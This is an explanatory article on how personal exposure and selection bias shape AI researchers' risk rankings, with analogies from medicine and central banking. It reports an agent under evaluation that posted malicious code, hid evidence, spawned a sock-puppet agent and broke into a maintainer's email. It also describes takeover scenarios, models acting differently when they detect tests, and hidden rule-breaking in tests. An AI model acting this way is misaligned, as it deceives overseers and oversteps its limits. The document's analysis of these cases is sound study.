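# Personal exposure as evidence in disputes among AI researchers over which risks dominate

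## The dispute over AI risks and the part experience plays in it

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about which of the technology's risks deserve the most attention. Some worry most that AI systems will escape human control. Others worry more about people using AI to do harm on purpose, about the errors and biases of products already on the market, or about the power that AI gives to the few companies that own the largest systems. Governments and laboratories cannot prepare equally for every risk, so the ranking affects which ones they prepare for most.

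Much of the argument over AI risks draws on personal experience. A researcher who has caught a model deceiving its users, or has spent years repairing the mistakes of a hiring tool, may well cite that experience as a reason to worry about one risk more than another. Researchers rely on experience partly because systematic records are limited. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found robust evidence for some risks, such as harms from AI-generated media, while the case for others rests on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) similarly reports many recorded incidents of misuse, but its evidence for catastrophic risks comes mainly from tests of model capabilities and expert judgement.

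### What researchers put first

In a loss of control scenario, AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely hard or impossible. Bengio and colleagues say this would require systems that are able to undermine human control, tend to do so, and are deployed in a way that gives them the opportunity. Some experts consider human extinction a plausible result. Others think AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

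The three scientists who shared a Turing Award for the research behind modern AI disagree about its danger. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warn of it, while Yann LeCun dismisses it. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a web page that accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligence, treats the disagreement as a sign of an immature technical field. That is a fair inference, but an outsider can't tell from the field's immaturity alone which camp is right.

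Deliberate misuse ranges from scams to weapons. When reporters for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* asked AI leaders in private which risk worried them most, almost all named a deadly pathogen, made with AI's help, that spreads too quietly and quickly to stop. The reporters call this plausible rather than likely. People already use AI for fraud, blackmail and cyberattacks. Two people who both rank misuse as the top risk may therefore be relying on quite different evidence.

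Researchers who focus on present harms point to biased decisions, misinformation, breaches of privacy and errors stated with confidence. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that the field of AI safety has favoured speculative, long-term risks over immediate ones that affect people unequally. In their survey of more than 4,000 researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry.

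Concern about concentration of power is about who owns and directs AI, so it applies even to systems that work exactly as their makers intend. In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues argued that pursuing autonomous systems that outperform humans tends to concentrate power and decision-making in an engineering elite. An expert who took part in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* explained that the problem persists because the organisations that develop AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits, which reinforces their advantage, and that technical measures alone can hardly reverse this.

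### Two positions from November 2026

Paul Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains AI models on people's ratings of their answers. He founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He opened his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, after which AI systems pursuing goals would control what happens on Earth as humans do now. Anyone who tried to stop them, even a president, would have as little success as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

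Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He hopes governments will lower the odds by slowing development. His estimate for the next year alone is about 10%, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. He was previously more hopeful. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as a longstanding believer that AI would take off relatively gradually and that people would make it safe.

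Part of Christiano's case rests on what people close to the technology have seen. He told the audience that the preceding three to six months had alarmed those who follow the field closely, and had brought "roughly the things we might expect to see shortly before something really bad". He also described a case that *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) recounts. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, was evaluating an agent (a system that acts with little supervision) based on Anthropic's model Claude. To complete its task, the agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When a human maintainer stood in the way, the agent hid evidence of what it had done, created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the request, and broke into the maintainer's email.

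In the same week, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan published a different view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They call advanced AI a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they hold that the pace of its effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in capabilities. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks, so the useful question is how to make testing faster. Narayanan and Kapoor had made a related argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, where they likened AI to electricity and the internet.

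Kapoor and colleagues also appeal to results they have seen. Many forecasts of explosive progress assume that AI will soon automate AI research. Kapoor and colleagues had agents attempt open-ended research, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. They take this as a sign of a growing gap between AI's rapid progress on tasks whose results a computer can easily check and its slower progress on long, messy tasks. They conclude that society should spread its effort over many defences, of which making models pursue the intended goals is only one. In their view, the most neglected defence is resilience, society's ability to absorb shocks and recover.

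A forecast of takeover and a forecast of slow social change can both sound plausible to the same person, because they address different questions. They conflict, however, on what institutions could do against a very capable system. Kapoor and colleagues see institutions as a source of stability, though in need of serious reform, while Christiano expects such a system to exploit institutions' weaknesses. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports a lecture in which Christiano described an AI that recruits human allies, plays people with conflicting goals against each other, and leaves the public unsure whether to blame AI, the government or the technology companies. The sock-puppet case and the rejected papers cannot settle this disagreement, since no system in either case faced a government trying to shut it down.

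### Terms for experience and for counting

A *threat model* is a person's account of what could go wrong, who or what would cause it, and how. Christiano's begins with training that rewards a system for high scores rather than for helping people. The system learns to game the scoring, and later, far more capable systems of this kind outmanoeuvre their human supervisors.

*Personal exposure* means the systems, users and incidents that a researcher has encountered firsthand. The sock-puppet case is part of the personal exposure of the testers who ran the evaluation. The audience in Toronto heard it as an *anecdote*, a report of one or a few events that may be accurate in every detail but leaves out the set of cases from which the events came.

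An *incident* is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, and a *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives a more formal definition of an incident. It covers direct or indirect harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal and human rights, property, communities or the environment. The paper classes near misses among *hazards*, events that "could plausibly lead" to an incident. Plausibility, however, depends on the observer's threat model. If a model lies to its supervisor during a test but does no damage, a researcher worried about AI takeover may record a near miss, while a sceptic may record a software defect.

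The *amount of use* is the number of opportunities that a failure had to occur, in conversations, users or miles driven. It is the denominator of the *failure rate*:

failure rate = number of failures ÷ amount of use

A list of 30 bad answers is equally long whether they came from 10,000 conversations (a rate of 0.3%) or 10 million (a rate of 0.0003%).

Researchers who study road accidents call this denominator "exposure". *Identifying and improving exposure measures* (2008), a road-safety report from the University of Adelaide, gives the equation as number of crashes = rate × exposure, where exposure might be distance travelled or time on the road. Wolfe, another road-safety writer, defined exposure as a measure of how often people are in a given traffic situation. Personal exposure is different, because a researcher may have seen hundreds of failures without knowing how many conversations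 produced them.

The unit of exposure also needs to be chosen carefully. Older drivers have a high crash rate per mile, but Rolison and Moutari (2017), in *Risk-Exposure Density and Mileage Bias in Crash Risk for Older Drivers*, point out that these drivers avoid highways and drive more on urban roads, which are more hazardous. Mileage alone therefore understates the risk older drivers face, so Rolison and Moutari combined it with the frequency and duration of travel. AI poses the same difficulty, because a one-line question to a chatbot and a task on which an agent works for hours both count as one use, even though the agent has far more chances to fail.

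### Five claims that experience may support

People who appeal to experience may be making any of several claims, and they often slide from one to the next.

The most modest claim from experience is that a failure can happen, and one well-documented case is enough to support it. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made a claim of this sort when he told the New York Times, in an interview that Prospect quotes, "We're catching our AIs lying". A critic can still dispute the word "lying" by asking whether the model held anything like a belief that its statement was false, but cannot refute the claim by showing that most conversations go well.

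Estimating how often the failure happens requires knowing how much the agents were used. Christiano's telling of the sock-puppet story did not include the number of evaluations in which an agent behaved properly.

Showing that a failure is becoming more common requires two rates, measured the same way at different times. Suppose a company records 100 failures in a million conversations one year and 300 in five million the next. Its staff have seen three times as many failures, but the rate has fallen from 1 to 0.6 per 10,000 conversations. Christiano's remark about the alarming trajectory of recent months is a claim about change, but it is partly about change in what AI systems can do, which a count of failures would not measure.

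Severity is how much harm a failure does, and it depends on the setting. In an example from Perset and Aranda, an explosion at a chemical plant is a greater risk in a densely populated area. A wrong line of code likewise does more damage in a power grid than in a student's homework. An observer can learn a good deal about severity from a single incident if the harm has occurred and someone has measured it. With a near miss, the observer has to estimate how much harm there would have been.

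The most ambitious claim is that one risk will matter more than others. Christiano made it when he said that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. To defend such a ranking, a researcher must also estimate the probability and severity of the rival risks, and forecast how AI systems and their uses will change. Ranking where effort should go also requires a view of what the effort would achieve. When Kapoor and colleagues call resilience neglected, their claim is about where effort should go, and someone who thinks takeover is likely could agree with them.

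### Two truthful researchers who disagree

Honest reports can leave a dispute unresolved, as an example with two invented researchers shows. One, the tester, works for a laboratory and sets up situations that give an AI agent an incentive to break a rule and hide that it did so. The other, the builder, runs a customer-service chatbot for a chain of shops. Over a year, they record the following.

| | Tester | Builder |
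|---|---|---|
| Amount of use | 2,000 test sessions | 400,000 customer conversations |
| Hidden rule-breaking | 60 cases | none seen |
| Wrong answers about refunds | outside the tests | 1,200 cases |

The tester reports that agents hide their rule-breaking in 3% of sessions and wants the field to work on this problem. The builder has never seen an agent do this, but does see wrong answers in 0.3% of conversations. Those cost customers an average of $40 each, or $48,000 over the year, and the builder wants the field to work on reliability.

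Neither the builder nor the tester has made a mistake, and their records are compatible. Suppose that one customer conversation in 100,000 offers the kind of temptation that the tester creates on purpose. The builder's 400,000 conversations would then include about four. If the agent gives in 3% of the time, the chance that it never did so is 0.97⁴, or about 89%. The builder would probably have seen nothing even if the tester's rate held in the shops, and might have missed a case because hiding is part of the failure.

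After sharing their evidence, the tester and the builder can agree that hidden rule-breaking is possible, common under temptation, and rare in customer service. The tester can also concede that the 60 cases harmed nobody. They may still rank the risks differently. The tester expects companies to give agents control of payments and software within a few years, and fears that an agent that hides one failure will disable the checks that catch other failures. The builder expects shops to hand over these powers slowly and withdraw them at the first sign of trouble.

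The tester might see one chance in 1,000 of a disaster costing $1 billion, an expected loss of $1 million, while the builder might see one chance in 100 million, an expected loss of $10. Compared with $48,000 of wrong refunds, hidden rule-breaking is a far larger risk by the tester's estimate and a far smaller one by the builder's. Neither took that probability from a log, because past frequency is a poor guide to an event that has never occurred. If they searched the builder's conversations together for temptations like the tester's, they could improve the guess of one in 100,000, but they would still disagree just as much about how much control companies will give to agents, and how soon.

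## How a researcher's sample of failures is selected

Neither the tester nor the builder drew a random sample from everything that AI systems got wrong that year, and no researcher could. *Selection* is any process that makes some events more likely than others to reach the person or database counting them. For a single person it works like this:

failures of one kind that a person sees = failures of that kind that happen × share of them that reach the person

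Suppose a company's products give 10,000 wrong answers in a month and deceive a user 10 times. A researcher on the company's deception team hears about one in 1,000 of the wrong answers and half of the deceptions, or 10 wrong answers and 5 deceptions. Deception is a third of this researcher's sample but only 0.1% of the failures. To recover the true totals, the researcher would have to divide each count by the share of cases they heard about (10 ÷ 0.001 = 10,000 wrong answers), but researchers hardly ever know those shares.

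### What reaches whom

People encounter many of the failures in their sample through their jobs. A lawyer who represents rejected job applicants sees biased hiring tools, and an engineer who maintains a coding agent sees files it has deleted.

People's jobs may also be correlated with their worries. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of professionals about attacks on machine learning. Those with a background in cybersecurity were more likely to be concerned, while a background in machine learning itself made no detectable difference. The evidence is weak because there were only 12 participants, and the p-values for security education and security work (0.017 and 0.035) would not remain significant after a standard correction for the study's six comparisons. Even a firm correlation would not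 show whether security work makes people worry or attracts people who already do.

The failures a researcher sees also depend on access. Staff at a laboratory use models before release and see failures that the company fixes before the public encounters them. They may also be able to read logs of what users do. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, concludes that the strongest evidence about a model's behaviour in ordinary use comes from private conversation data, which only developers hold. Even this study, which analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, left out business accounts, temporary chats, software built on OpenAI's models and every conversation with an attached file. It would therefore have missed a failure that arises mostly when people upload contracts.

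Outsiders can also estimate how often a model will fail, though less accurately. To forecast failures, Williams and colleagues cut real conversations off just before the model's reply, had a newer model write the reply, and counted the bad replies. When they used recent private conversations, their forecasts differed from the rates later seen in use by an average factor of 1.75. When they used WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose contributors shared their chats in return for free access to ChatGPT, the average factor rose to 2.44, which is still close enough to separate common failures from rare ones.

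Researchers known for studying a harm also hear from people who think they have suffered it. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of a psychosis or mania emergency. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* mentions that figure alongside the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive had reported. Together, the two figures imply about 560,000 people a week. If one in 10,000 of them wrote to a researcher well known for studying this harm, that researcher would receive about 56 letters a week, while a colleague known for work on copyright would probably receive none.

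Those 560,000 people show signs of illness that may have nothing to do with the chatbot, but the ones who write to an AI researcher are likely to suspect a connection. More people will also write in after a researcher warns in a newspaper about a harm they recognise, even if the harm is no more common than before.

### Looking for failures and meeting them

Some researchers find failures by trying to cause them. OpenAI keeps a set of test prompts, called Challenging Prompts, which it took from real conversations because they had led its models to misbehave. Williams and colleagues list GPT-5.4's results on these prompts beside its rates of misbehavior in ordinary use.

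| Disallowed content | Per 100,000 replies to hard prompts | Per 100,000 replies in ordinary use | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16,900 | 13.7 | about 1,200 |
| Harassment | 21,000 | 63.4 | about 330 |
| Hate | 5,700 | 39.0 | about 150 |
| Sexual content | 6,700 | 110.2 | about 60 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0 | 11.4 | 0 |

A tester working through the hard prompts on violence would see about one bad reply in every six, while someone reading ordinary conversations would see roughly one in every 7,300.

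No single factor converts the tester's failure rates into the rates in ordinary use. On hard prompts, violent content was two and a half times as common as sexual content, but in ordinary use sexual content was eight times as common as violent content. A tester and a moderator who ranked these two problems from their own experience would therefore put them in opposite orders. The hard prompts on non-violent wrongdoing produced no failures, although ordinary users encountered some.

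Hard prompts also predicted changes poorly. Across three model releases, Williams and colleagues found 13 cases in which the rate of some type of disallowed content in ordinary use rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Results on hard prompts moved in the right direction in 7 of the 13, about what would be expected by chance. Rerunning ordinary conversations gave the right direction in 12, but overall that method did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor. It also underestimated, by a factor of 21, how often the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched.

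OpenAI warned in 2025 that error rates on its hard tests "are not representative of average production traffic". On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 behaved as intended in 27% of cases and the updated version in 92%. Without that warning, a reader might take the 27% for an ordinary rate and conclude that the older model mishandled nearly three-quarters of all conversations about mental health.

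Deliberate testing is further complicated because models can often tell a test from a real request. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort sessions into tests and ordinary use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the sessions in every group of conventional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of ordinary conversations. In tests of alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended), the model wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% in ordinary use. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would under the same temptation elsewhere. The failure rate a tester finds can therefore be too low an estimate for tempting situations in real use, even when it is far too high for ordinary use.

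### The clinician's illusion

Failures that last longer are easier to run into. In psychiatry, for example, clinicians and researchers have disagreed about the long-term outlook for people with schizophrenia, alcoholism and opiate addiction. In 1984 the psychologists Patricia Cohen and Jacob Cohen traced part of the disagreement to the patients each group sees. Clinicians see people who are currently ill, and someone who stays ill for years is more likely to be among them than someone who recovers in a month. Research samples come closer to including everyone who ever falls ill, so they contain more of the people who recover quickly. Cohen and Cohen called this bias the *clinician's illusion*.

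Statisticians call the mechanism length bias. *A Comparison of Information Concerning the Regression Parameter* gives the formula:

f_D(y) = y × f(y) ÷ μ

Here f(y) is the share of all episodes that have length y, μ is the average length of all episodes, and f_D(y) is the share of episodes in progress at a given moment that have length y. The multiplier y appears because an episode's chance of being in progress at that moment is proportional to its length.

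Suppose 100 episodes of a problem begin every month, of which 90 last one month and 10 last 24 months. The average length is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 24 = 3.3 months. On any given day, 90 short episodes and 10 × 24 = 240 long ones are in progress. Long episodes therefore make up 10% of all cases but 240 ÷ 330, or 73%, of those that someone who looks on a given day would find. The episodes found this way last 17.7 months on average, more than five times the average for all episodes.

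The same arithmetic applies to an engineer who judges a product by its list of unresolved bugs, or a therapist whose patients include people with lasting delusions about a chatbot. The engineer sees few bugs that were fixed quickly, and the therapist sees few users who recovered quickly. The engineer could remove the bias by counting every bug on the day it was opened. Dividing the number of current cases of each length by that length also works in principle (90 ÷ 1 and 240 ÷ 24 give back 90 and 10), but nobody knows the full length of an episode that hasn't ended, and at a random moment an episode is, on average, only half over.

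The formula assumes that episodes have been starting at a steady rate for a long time, so it doesn't fit a new product, whose long episodes have not had time to accumulate. In the example, if the first episodes began two months ago, 20 long ones would be in progress alongside the 90 short ones, making up 18% of the total. After a year, the share would be 57%. A support worker might conclude that the product's problems were becoming harder to solve, even though the mix of new problems had not changed.

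The clinician's sample is misleading about the prospects of someone whose trouble has just begun, because nine in ten such people will be well within a month. But a clinic deciding how many beds to provide would still do well to count the people who are ill now, because the long episodes account for 73% of all the months of trouble.

### Equal samples and different impressions

Chance alone can lead honest people to disagree. If each use of a system fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ.

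If a failure happens once in 1,000 uses and each researcher uses the system 500 times, about 61% of researchers will see no failures (0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61). Another 30% will see exactly one, which is an observed rate of 1 in 500, twice the true rate. The remaining 9% will see two or more, so their observed rate will be at least four times the true rate. No researcher can observe the true rate, because it corresponds to half a failure in 500 uses.

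If only those who have seen a failure write about it, the writers will have seen 1.27 each on average. A reader who pooled their reports would calculate a rate two and a half times too high, even though every report was accurate.

The researchers' experiences become more alike with more use. After 5,000 uses each, fewer than 1% of them would still have seen no failures. *Bayesian reasoning in residents' preliminary diagnoses* applies similar reasoning to doctors in training. Each doctor treats a different set of patients and so may form a different belief about how common a disease is, but the experiences of doctors in the same programme should become more alike over three years.

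That works because those doctors draw on much the same pool of patients. Researchers who draw on different pools may never converge. If a failure occurs in 10% of conversations in one language and never in any other, and 1% of researchers work in that language, the average rate across all researchers is still 1 in 1,000. After 500 uses, those who work in the language have seen about 50 failures each and the other 99% have seen none, and another 5,000 uses would not bring their estimates of the rate any closer. The tester and the builder are in this position. The builder would learn much more about hidden rule-breaking from an afternoon with the tester's set-ups than from an extra year of refund queries.

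Even very large samples can miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of 1 million would probably miss. The chance of missing it is about 90%. Yet if each of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users had one conversation a week, the failure would happen about 80 times a week. The people affected would know about it, while a developer who had seen no failures in a million conversations could truthfully say that it had never appeared. Finding no failures in a sample puts an upper limit on the failure rate but can't show that the rate is zero.

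### Attacks in papers and systems in use

In AI security research, selection can affect the whole field. Academics study an attack by assuming that the attacker can do certain things, such as alter some of the training data or send the system many queries. If few real systems allow attackers to do these things, a researcher can spend years breaking models and learn little about how many products are open to attack.

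Between April and July 2023, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry to find out how common the assumptions were in practice. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), they compared the responses with published reviews of six kinds of attack. These included evasion, in which an attacker subtly changes an input so that the system misreads it, and model stealing, in which an attacker copies a system by studying its outputs. Both usually require the attacker to query the system.

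| Queries the attacker can send | Evasion papers | Model-stealing papers | Practitioners' systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 2 | 5 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 9 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 16 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | – | 10 | 1.1% |
| No limit | – | – | 15.6% |

(The other 19.1% of practitioners did not answer.) Most of the papers fall in the middle rows, and most of the systems fall at the two ends. The gap is smaller than it looks, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on a system that allows an unlimited number. About 29% of systems allowed at least 100 queries. Attacks that need fewer would reach another 15.5%.

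The mismatch was clearer for poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with training data to make a model worse. Of 16 papers in one review, 13 assumed the attacker could alter between 10% and 30% of the data, and the other 3 assumed more. Only 6.6% of practitioners said their training data was open to the public. Attackers could still plant bad data on the websites where companies collect it, but at most about 11% of practitioners took between 10% and 30% of their data from public sources. Evasion attacks that begin with full knowledge of a model also matched practice poorly, since only 4.1% of practitioners gave outsiders the access these attacks need.

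Grosse and colleagues found that all six attacks were possible against some systems, which made the academic work relevant, but that this work often assumed too much in the attacker's favour. Their respondents were volunteers, mostly from Europe and North America, who described their own systems, and weaknesses may be more common than practitioners realise. The survey is also dated, since it excluded people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, and few companies in 2023 had agents that read web pages and act on what they find.

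Research on those newer systems has a similar gap. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) reviews studies of AI systems that search the web and write reports, along with related search tools. It found that 55.9% of the studies used simulated or offline material and only 32.4% used the real web. No study had tested, from start to finish, whether an attacker could corrupt a commercial research agent's output by planting false material. According to *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026), researchers also produce more work on attacking AI systems than on defending them, which leaves a literature "rich in demonstrated vulnerabilities". A newcomer who learns the field from its papers will therefore read about far more systems that failed than systems that withstood attack.

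Practitioners' rankings of risks don't closely match recorded incidents. OWASP, a software security nonprofit, publishes a list of the ten main risks for applications built on large language models. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) compared the votes of about 29 practitioners with 6,639 incidents from public databases. The practitioners ranked prompt injection (hiding instructions in the text a model reads) first out of 20 risks, but it ranked twelfth in the incident data. Misinformation ranked thirteenth in the vote and second in the data. Agreement between the two rankings was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

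The practitioners may still have been right. Lambros and Wilson suggest that companies defend against prompt injection so actively that few successful attacks reach the public record. A practitioner who spends every week blocking attempts has good reason to rank the risk highly. Another risk, the corruption of an agent's long-term memory, came fourth in the vote but sixteenth in the data, perhaps because it is too new to have left many records.

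The incident ranking also has weaknesses, because it depends on which events reach a public database and on how AI models sorted the reports into categories. Misinformation ranks high largely because of a small set of 342 reports of social harms, and nobody had measured how accurately the models sorted them. Lambros and Wilson, who help to lead the OWASP project, describe both rankings as biased. The official 2026 list gives the vote three times as much weight as the incidents and ranks misinformation seventh.

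## How experts' judgements change after an incident of their own

Selection determines which failures a researcher encounters. It is harder to study what the researcher concludes from them, because people who already worry about a failure may go looking for it. If a bad outcome instead occurs at random in one of an expert's cases, comparing the expert's decisions before and after shows how much it influenced them. Hospitals keep the records needed for this comparison.

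### A bleed on warfarin

Doctors give warfarin, a blood thinner, to people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can send a clot to the brain. The drug makes a stroke less likely and serious bleeding more likely. In *Impact of adverse events on prescribing warfarin in patients with atrial fibrillation*, Choudhry, Anderson and colleagues (2006) used Ontario health records to find out what physicians did after one of their own patients bled.

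Choudhry and colleagues studied 116,200 patients with atrial fibrillation, of whom 3,921 returned to hospital with bleeding in the gut or brain while taking warfarin. For 530 of the physicians responsible for these patients, the records also included another patient with atrial fibrillation from the 90 days before the bleed and one from the 90 days after. The researchers compared these two patients as a matched pair. Since the same physician treated both, the physician's training and general attitude to risk could not explain a difference between them.

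Before the bleed, 48.5% of the patients received warfarin, and afterwards 41.9% did. Adjusted for the patients' own risks of stroke and bleeding, the odds of a prescription fell by 21% (odds ratio 0.79, 95% interval 0.62 to 1.00). Odds are the chance of getting the drug divided by the chance of not getting it, so a 21% fall in the odds would take the share of patients getting warfarin from 48.5% to about 43%.

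The interval just touches 1, which would mean no change, so the first three months alone are borderline evidence. Choudhry and colleagues also looked at patients treated later in the year, again comparing them with patients from the 90 days before the event. The table gives the odds ratios, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Days after the event | Warfarin, after a bleed | Control drug, after a bleed | Warfarin, after a stroke |
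|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 90 | 0.79 (0.62–1.00) | 1.13 (0.87–1.47) | 0.95 (0.75–1.19) |
| 91 to 180 | 0.60 (0.46–0.79) | 1.16 (0.90–1.51) | 1.05 (0.82–1.34) |
| 181 to 270 | 0.61 (0.46–0.81) | 1.11 (0.84–1.46) | 1.22 (0.96–1.55) |
| 271 to 360 | 0.72 (0.54–0.97) | 1.06 (0.79–1.41) | 1.23 (0.96–1.58) |

The drop was larger after three months than before. One likely reason, which Choudhry and colleagues raise as a possibility, is that some physicians had not yet heard about the bleed when they saw their next patient. The confidence intervals overlap, though, so the difference may be partly noise. The four rows are also not independent confirmations, because they share most of their "before" patients. If those patients happened to receive warfarin unusually often, every row would show a fall.

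The control drug was an ACE inhibitor, a common treatment for high blood pressure and heart failure. Prescriptions for it did not change detectably. They should have changed if the physicians had become warier of prescribing in general, or if their later patients had healthier hearts. This does not rule out every other explanation. A physician is more likely to have a patient bleed on warfarin during a period of prescribing it freely, and such a period may end even without a bleed.

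Another 704 physicians had a patient who suffered a stroke while not taking warfarin. Such a stroke is a reason to prescribe more warfarin, yet Choudhry and colleagues found no significant change in prescribing. They suggest that physicians feel more regret over harm from a treatment they gave than over harm from one they withheld. The asymmetry in prescribing is uncertain, however, because the study had an 80% chance of detecting a 30% rise in the odds and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. By the second half of the year, the odds ratio after a stroke was above 1.2, with an interval extending past 1.5, so prescribing may have risen slowly and modestly.

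Most of the evidence suggests that the physicians were wrong to prescribe less warfarin after a patient's bleed. Clinical trials had already shown that warfarin prevents strokes, only 30% to 60% of suitable patients were taking it, and about 92% of the patients in the study, before and after the bleed, were at high risk of a stroke. A physician could learn almost nothing about the next patient from one patient's bleed, but the next patient still became less likely to get a drug that guidelines favoured.

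### Deliveries and blood clots

Obstetricians also react to their last bad case, though much more weakly. In a 2021 study in *Science*, the health economist Manasvini Singh examined 86,345 deliveries by 231 physicians at two hospitals over 21 years. Singh tested whether physicians switch delivery methods after a complication, a habit that the health news outlet Tradeoffs calls "win-stay, lose-switch". According to UMass Amherst, where Singh worked, a physician's next patient was 0.6 to 2.4 percentage points more likely to have a vaginal delivery after a complicated caesarean, and 0.1 to 1.1 points more likely to have a caesarean after a complicated vaginal delivery.

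The ranges reflect different statistical models. At the top of the first range, about one delivery in 42 would change after a complicated caesarean, and at the bottom of the second, one in 1,000. Singh argues that even small shifts matter, because only the order of arrival connects the two patients and no evidence shows that switching avoids further complications. A physician might reply that a complication is evidence about their own skill, but one more bad outcome should barely change an opinion based on the roughly 370 deliveries that each physician in the study handled on average.

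It is less clear that the reaction is a mistake in the emergency department. A pulmonary embolism is a dangerous blood clot in the lung. It is easy to miss because its main symptom, shortness of breath, has many more common causes. Ly (2021), in *The Influence of the Availability Heuristic on Physicians in the Emergency Department*, followed 7,370 physicians through 416,720 visits for shortness of breath at 104 US hospitals for military veterans. Physicians tested for embolism in 9.0% of visits. In the ten days after a physician diagnosed an embolism, their testing rate was 1.4 percentage points higher (95% interval 0.4 to 2.3), a relative increase of about 15%.

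Ly ran checks similar to the control-drug comparison in Ontario. Physicians did not order detectably more embolism tests after diagnosing a collapsed lung, or detectably more thyroid tests or hand X-rays after diagnosing an embolism. Fear of lawsuits is an unlikely cause, since patients cannot sue these physicians for malpractice in civil court.

Ly concludes that the increase does not persist, because no later ten-day period differed significantly from the ten days before the diagnosis. Another of Ly's estimates makes that doubtful. Testing was 0.87 points higher over the 60 days after a diagnosis than over the 60 days before, but a 1.4-point rise that ended after ten days would average only about 0.2 points over 60. The two calculations use different baselines, which may explain part of the gap, but the effect may also have faded more slowly than Ly's conclusion implies.

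Ly could not tell whether the extra tests were wasteful, since they could have added to existing overtesting or corrected earlier undertesting. Counting how many tests found a clot would not help, because the period before a diagnosis by definition contains no diagnosed clots.

### Central bankers and the inflation they lived through

Doctors often decide quickly and alone, whereas the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, deliberates as a group with months of data, a professional staff and a standard forecast. *The Making of Hawks and Doves* (Malmendier, Nagel and Yan, 2017) examines whether members' life experiences still influenced their votes between 1951 and 2014.

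For every member and meeting, they calculated the forecast that a person would make from the inflation of that person's lifetime alone, using a simple rule:

expected inflation = a + b × current inflation

The numbers a and b are the values that best fit the years the member had lived through. A member who remembers high, persistent inflation therefore gets a higher forecast than a younger colleague, even though both can look up the same history.

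Differences in these forecasts helped to predict dissent. A member whose forecast was one standard deviation above the meeting's average was about a third more likely than usual to vote against the majority for tighter policy, and about a third less likely to do so for looser policy. Members with higher forecasts also used more "hawkish" language in speeches, sounding keener to hold inflation down.

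Malmendier and colleagues estimate that members gave at least 37% of the weight in their published forecasts to the forecast based on their lifetime experience. If a member gave it 37% and the staff's forecast the rest, a staff forecast of 2% and a lifetime forecast of 4% would produce a published forecast of about 2.7% (0.63 × 2 + 0.37 × 4). Christina and David Romer had earlier found that departing from the staff's forecast made members' forecasts less accurate. To the extent that personal experience caused those departures, it made the forecasts worse.

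Members of different ages differ in more than their experience of inflation. For example, they learned different economics as students. Experience could also change how much people dislike an outcome as well as how likely they think it is. Someone who lived through the 1970s may expect more inflation, or may expect the same amount and dislike it more. Malmendier and colleagues favour the first explanation because experience predicts members' forecasts as well as their votes. The Ontario records cannot separate the two explanations, since a physician may know exactly how often warfarin causes bleeding and still dread another case.

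### Too much weight and too little

Choudhry and colleagues explain their results by the *availability heuristic*, as does Ly. The term comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, and it means judging how likely an event is by how easily an example comes to mind. A doctor can easily recall a patient's haemorrhage, so another one seems more likely than it is.

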